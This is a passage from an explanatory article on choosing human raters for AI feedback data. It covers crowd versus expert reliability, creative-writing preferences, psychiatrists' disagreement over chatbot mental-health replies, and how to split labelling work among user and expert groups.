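The 60% is 18 of 30 cases, with a 95% interval of 42% to 75%. The trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge. The crowd's average rating agreed with their average about as well (0.41) as they agreed with each other (0.40), although averaging reduces noise and so raises the crowd's figure. Endorsement isn't always a mistake either, since the user's landlord may really have cheated them. Chi and colleagues didn't measure how the replies affected anyone's mood or behaviour, and their crowd raters were reading about strangers' problems. The study shows that helpfulness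 ratings can fail to reveal a behaviour that a developer may want to limit, but it doesn't show that the users would have been better off with another reply.

Hiring more crowd raters would help only with random errors. If one rater's reliability is ρ, meaning the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

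For endorsement, a single crowd rater had a reliability of 0.08. Averaging three raters would raise it to 0.21, and it would take about 35 to reach 0.75, a common threshold for excellent reliability. But if most people overlook the same kind of agreement, the average of 35 ratings will be stable but still miss it.

### Whose taste counts as good writing?

Experts' advantage is less obvious when the question is about taste. Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of about five sentences using three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The experts were two psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing, and the non-experts were 96 crowd raters. Three language models also judged the stories. Here are the average creativity ratings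 on a five-point scale:

| Raters | Stories by people | Stories by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.58 | 2.33 |
| Non-experts | 2.45 | 3.65 |
| Language models | 2.41 | 4.26 |

The experts tended to rate stories higher when they differed from the others written with the same words. Non-experts and language models tended to rate those stories lower and preferred stories with more unique words. The language models' stories were wordier and more alike. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, whereas no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

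Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that complex language seems more creative to untrained readers. This is plausible, but the experts also rated all 431 stories, while each non-expert rated about 14 on average. Anyone would find the thirtieth story set "in the heart of" somewhere less original than the first. Like the non-experts, a user who asks for a single story won't see that repetition. The experts also correctly identified whether a story was written by a human or an AI 94% of the time, so they may have marked down stories they recognised as AI-written.

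A larger study used more highly trained readers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers trained at leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated crowd readers. Both groups chose between passages in the style of well-known authors without knowing whether a trained writer or an AI had written them. The researchers either prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all models from 2024, or fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage for its quality:

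| AI passages | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From prompted models | 27% | 57% |
| From models fine-tuned on the author | 58% | 70% |

The paper reports the first row as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. Converting them the same way as the published figures in the second row gives these percentages.

The two groups reached opposite verdicts on the prompted models. Once the models were fine-tuned, both groups preferred the AI passages, so the trained writers weren't rejecting everything a machine wrote. Clichés explained part of their dislike of the prompted models' passages. But they had also written the human passages, and although they never judged their own, they may have favoured the kind of writing their programmes teach.

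General readers hardly agreed about the quality of the prompted passages. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. A developer would therefore need far more crowd labels than expert labels to learn which passage each group tends to prefer. The crowd's opinions still matter, because readers can disagree just because their tastes differ. When a parent asks for a bedtime story, the family's enjoyment is what counts. Trained writers' opinions are probably more useful for helping a novelist with a manuscript.

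A reward model may need expert labels to predict expert taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) had 11 annotators with eight hours of training score creative writing. It then used their scores to choose 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese in which neither text had obvious errors or was much longer than the other. On average, four ordinary reward models picked the annotators' favourite only 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The result is slightly less damning because one of the four was built for mathematics. Two of the four have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error, but leaving one out would raise the average only to 53.5%.

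A reward model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing did much better, scoring 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese, so the annotators' taste was predictable. But their highest score was for writing "suitable for publication", and the study didn't test whether ordinary users would make the same choices.

### When experts disagree

A small panel's ratings may simply reflect its members' individual opinions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and potential harm.

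The reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 depending on the factor, and was 0.27 for all factors together. Researchers usually consider a reliability below 0.40 poor. By the formula above, the average of three psychiatrists' ratings has a reliability of about 0.53, and it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75.

These figures may make the disagreement look worse than it was. If the chatbots' responses were similar in quality, even small differences between raters would produce low reliability. The psychiatrists' ratings typically differed from their average by about half a point. However, they disagreed more about some of the most dangerous cases, with an average deviation of 0.60 points for responses that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for responses that might punish behaviour linked to attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

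Much of the disagreement was about principles, which more ratings can't settle. For example, the psychiatrists differed on how explicitly a response had to state the limits of AI. One rated 92% of the responses 2 and later explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Of the 170 responses that the lenient psychiatrist rated 4, the strict one rated 163 as 2. Averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which neither of them would have chosen.

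A narrower question would remove some of this conflict. Any two psychiatrists should agree on whether a response contains a reminder that it comes from an AI. The developer can decide separately and openly, after hearing their arguments, whether it should contain one. Because few responses included the reminder, the strict psychiatrist's scores hardly varied, and a reward model that learns from differences in score would have learned almost nothing from them. Adding versions of the responses with a reminder would let it learn that psychiatrist's standard.

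Experts can also disagree with themselves. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who had scored AI-generated business proposals on six criteria. When the experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same. Another 37.5% had risen by one point and 25% had fallen by one. These percentages could come from as few as eight scores, so they don't reliably estimate how often experts change their scores.

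Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small Llama model reproduce each expert's scores. Even the best combination of method and expert matched the exact score only 46% of the time. In one method, they edited the model using information about the expert. Adding the expert's own description of how they scored proposals made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts and better for only one. The researchers think experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words, but acknowledge that the experts wrote these descriptions after scoring and may have been justifying scores they had already given. The editing method, which people mostly use to change facts stored in a model, may also be unsuited to rules of judgement.

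With model editing, technical validity was easier to reproduce (36% average accuracy) than innovativeness (4%). An expert judging whether an idea is new has to know what else exists, which the proposal alone doesn't show.

Carefully chosen specialists don't necessarily agree with each other more than other raters do. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming and fluency for other languages. After removing outlying ratings and the most disputed comparisons, they report an agreement of 0.89, where 1 is perfect. The filtered figures were almost identical for general questions (0.896), science (0.894) and programming (0.897).

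Wang and colleagues also noticed that raters managed by one company usually expressed clear preferences, while those managed by another company more often rated responses as nearly tied. The second group judged the non-English responses. The companies may have trained their raters differently, or the non-English prompts may have been easier. A developer who compares two groups of raters should check that both had the same instructions and judged the same responses. Otherwise, the developer may mistake the effects of management for a difference in expertise.

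### Who should answer each question?

The evidence supports dividing the work by the kind of judgement each question requires:

| Feedback target | Raters best placed to answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Users for style, domain experts for correctness and consequences | Users know what they prefer but may miss an error |
| Overall liking | Users, or crowd raters who resemble them | Liking is a fact about the person who reads the answer |
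| Just-about-right judgement | Users for length, warmth and formality, domain experts for necessary content | Readers know when they are bored but not always which warning is missing |
| Ideal point | Users for the ideal, a trained panel or software for the intensity | An ideal is a preference, but measuring needs a consistent scale |

**Pairwise preference** needs the most care because the usual question, "Which is better?", doesn't specify in what way. If 90 out of 100 users prefer the friendly answer with the bleach, adding three chemists' votes against it only changes the result from 90–10 to 90–13. As with risky requests, the chemists should judge safety first, and the users' votes should decide only among the safe answers.

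Ratings of **overall liking** should come from people who resemble the chatbot's users. These are sometimes experts, as when the chatbot is for professional programmers. A trained panel is a poor choice because its members have learned to analyse answers in a way that ordinary readers don't. Crowd raters are a better substitute, but they usually haven't asked the question themselves and won't be affected by the answer. A developer can reduce this problem by recruiting raters who need the answer, such as people with a kettle to descale for a question about descaling.

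To make a **just-about-right judgement**, a rater has to know how much of an attribute a response has and how much the reader needs. Users can usually judge this for length or warmth. They can't reliably judge whether an answer has enough safety warnings, because they won't notice a missing warning about a danger they've never heard of. Domain experts can, but they shouldn't decide how technical the explanation ought to be, because they may forget what a beginner doesn't know. A trained panel can measure how technical the explanation is, but is no better placed than others to judge whether that suits the reader.

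**Ideal points** benefit most from combining raters, provided that everyone's numbers refer to the same scale. The kettle rater in the discussion of ideal points gave the 180-word answer a perceived length of 40, the 400-word answer a length of 85, and an ideal of 42. If perceived length rises evenly between those two answers, the ideal is

180 + (42 − 40)/(85 − 40) × (400 − 180) ≈ 190 words

Software can count words, so length needs no panel. For warmth, a panel's ratings would replace the word count. The panel would rate some of the same answers as the users, so that the developer could convert the users' ideals to the panel's scale in the same way. Without those shared answers, a user's 7 for ideal warmth might correspond to the panel's 5 or 9.

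Developers also need to record who gave each label. Jha wanted to include HelpSteer2 and PRISM in the comparison of rater groups but couldn't, because HelpSteer2 contained only combined scores with no rater identities and no two PRISM participants had rated the same response. A developer can have users and experts judge the same few hundred responses, store every label separately, and find out where the two groups disagree before training a reward model on either group's labels.
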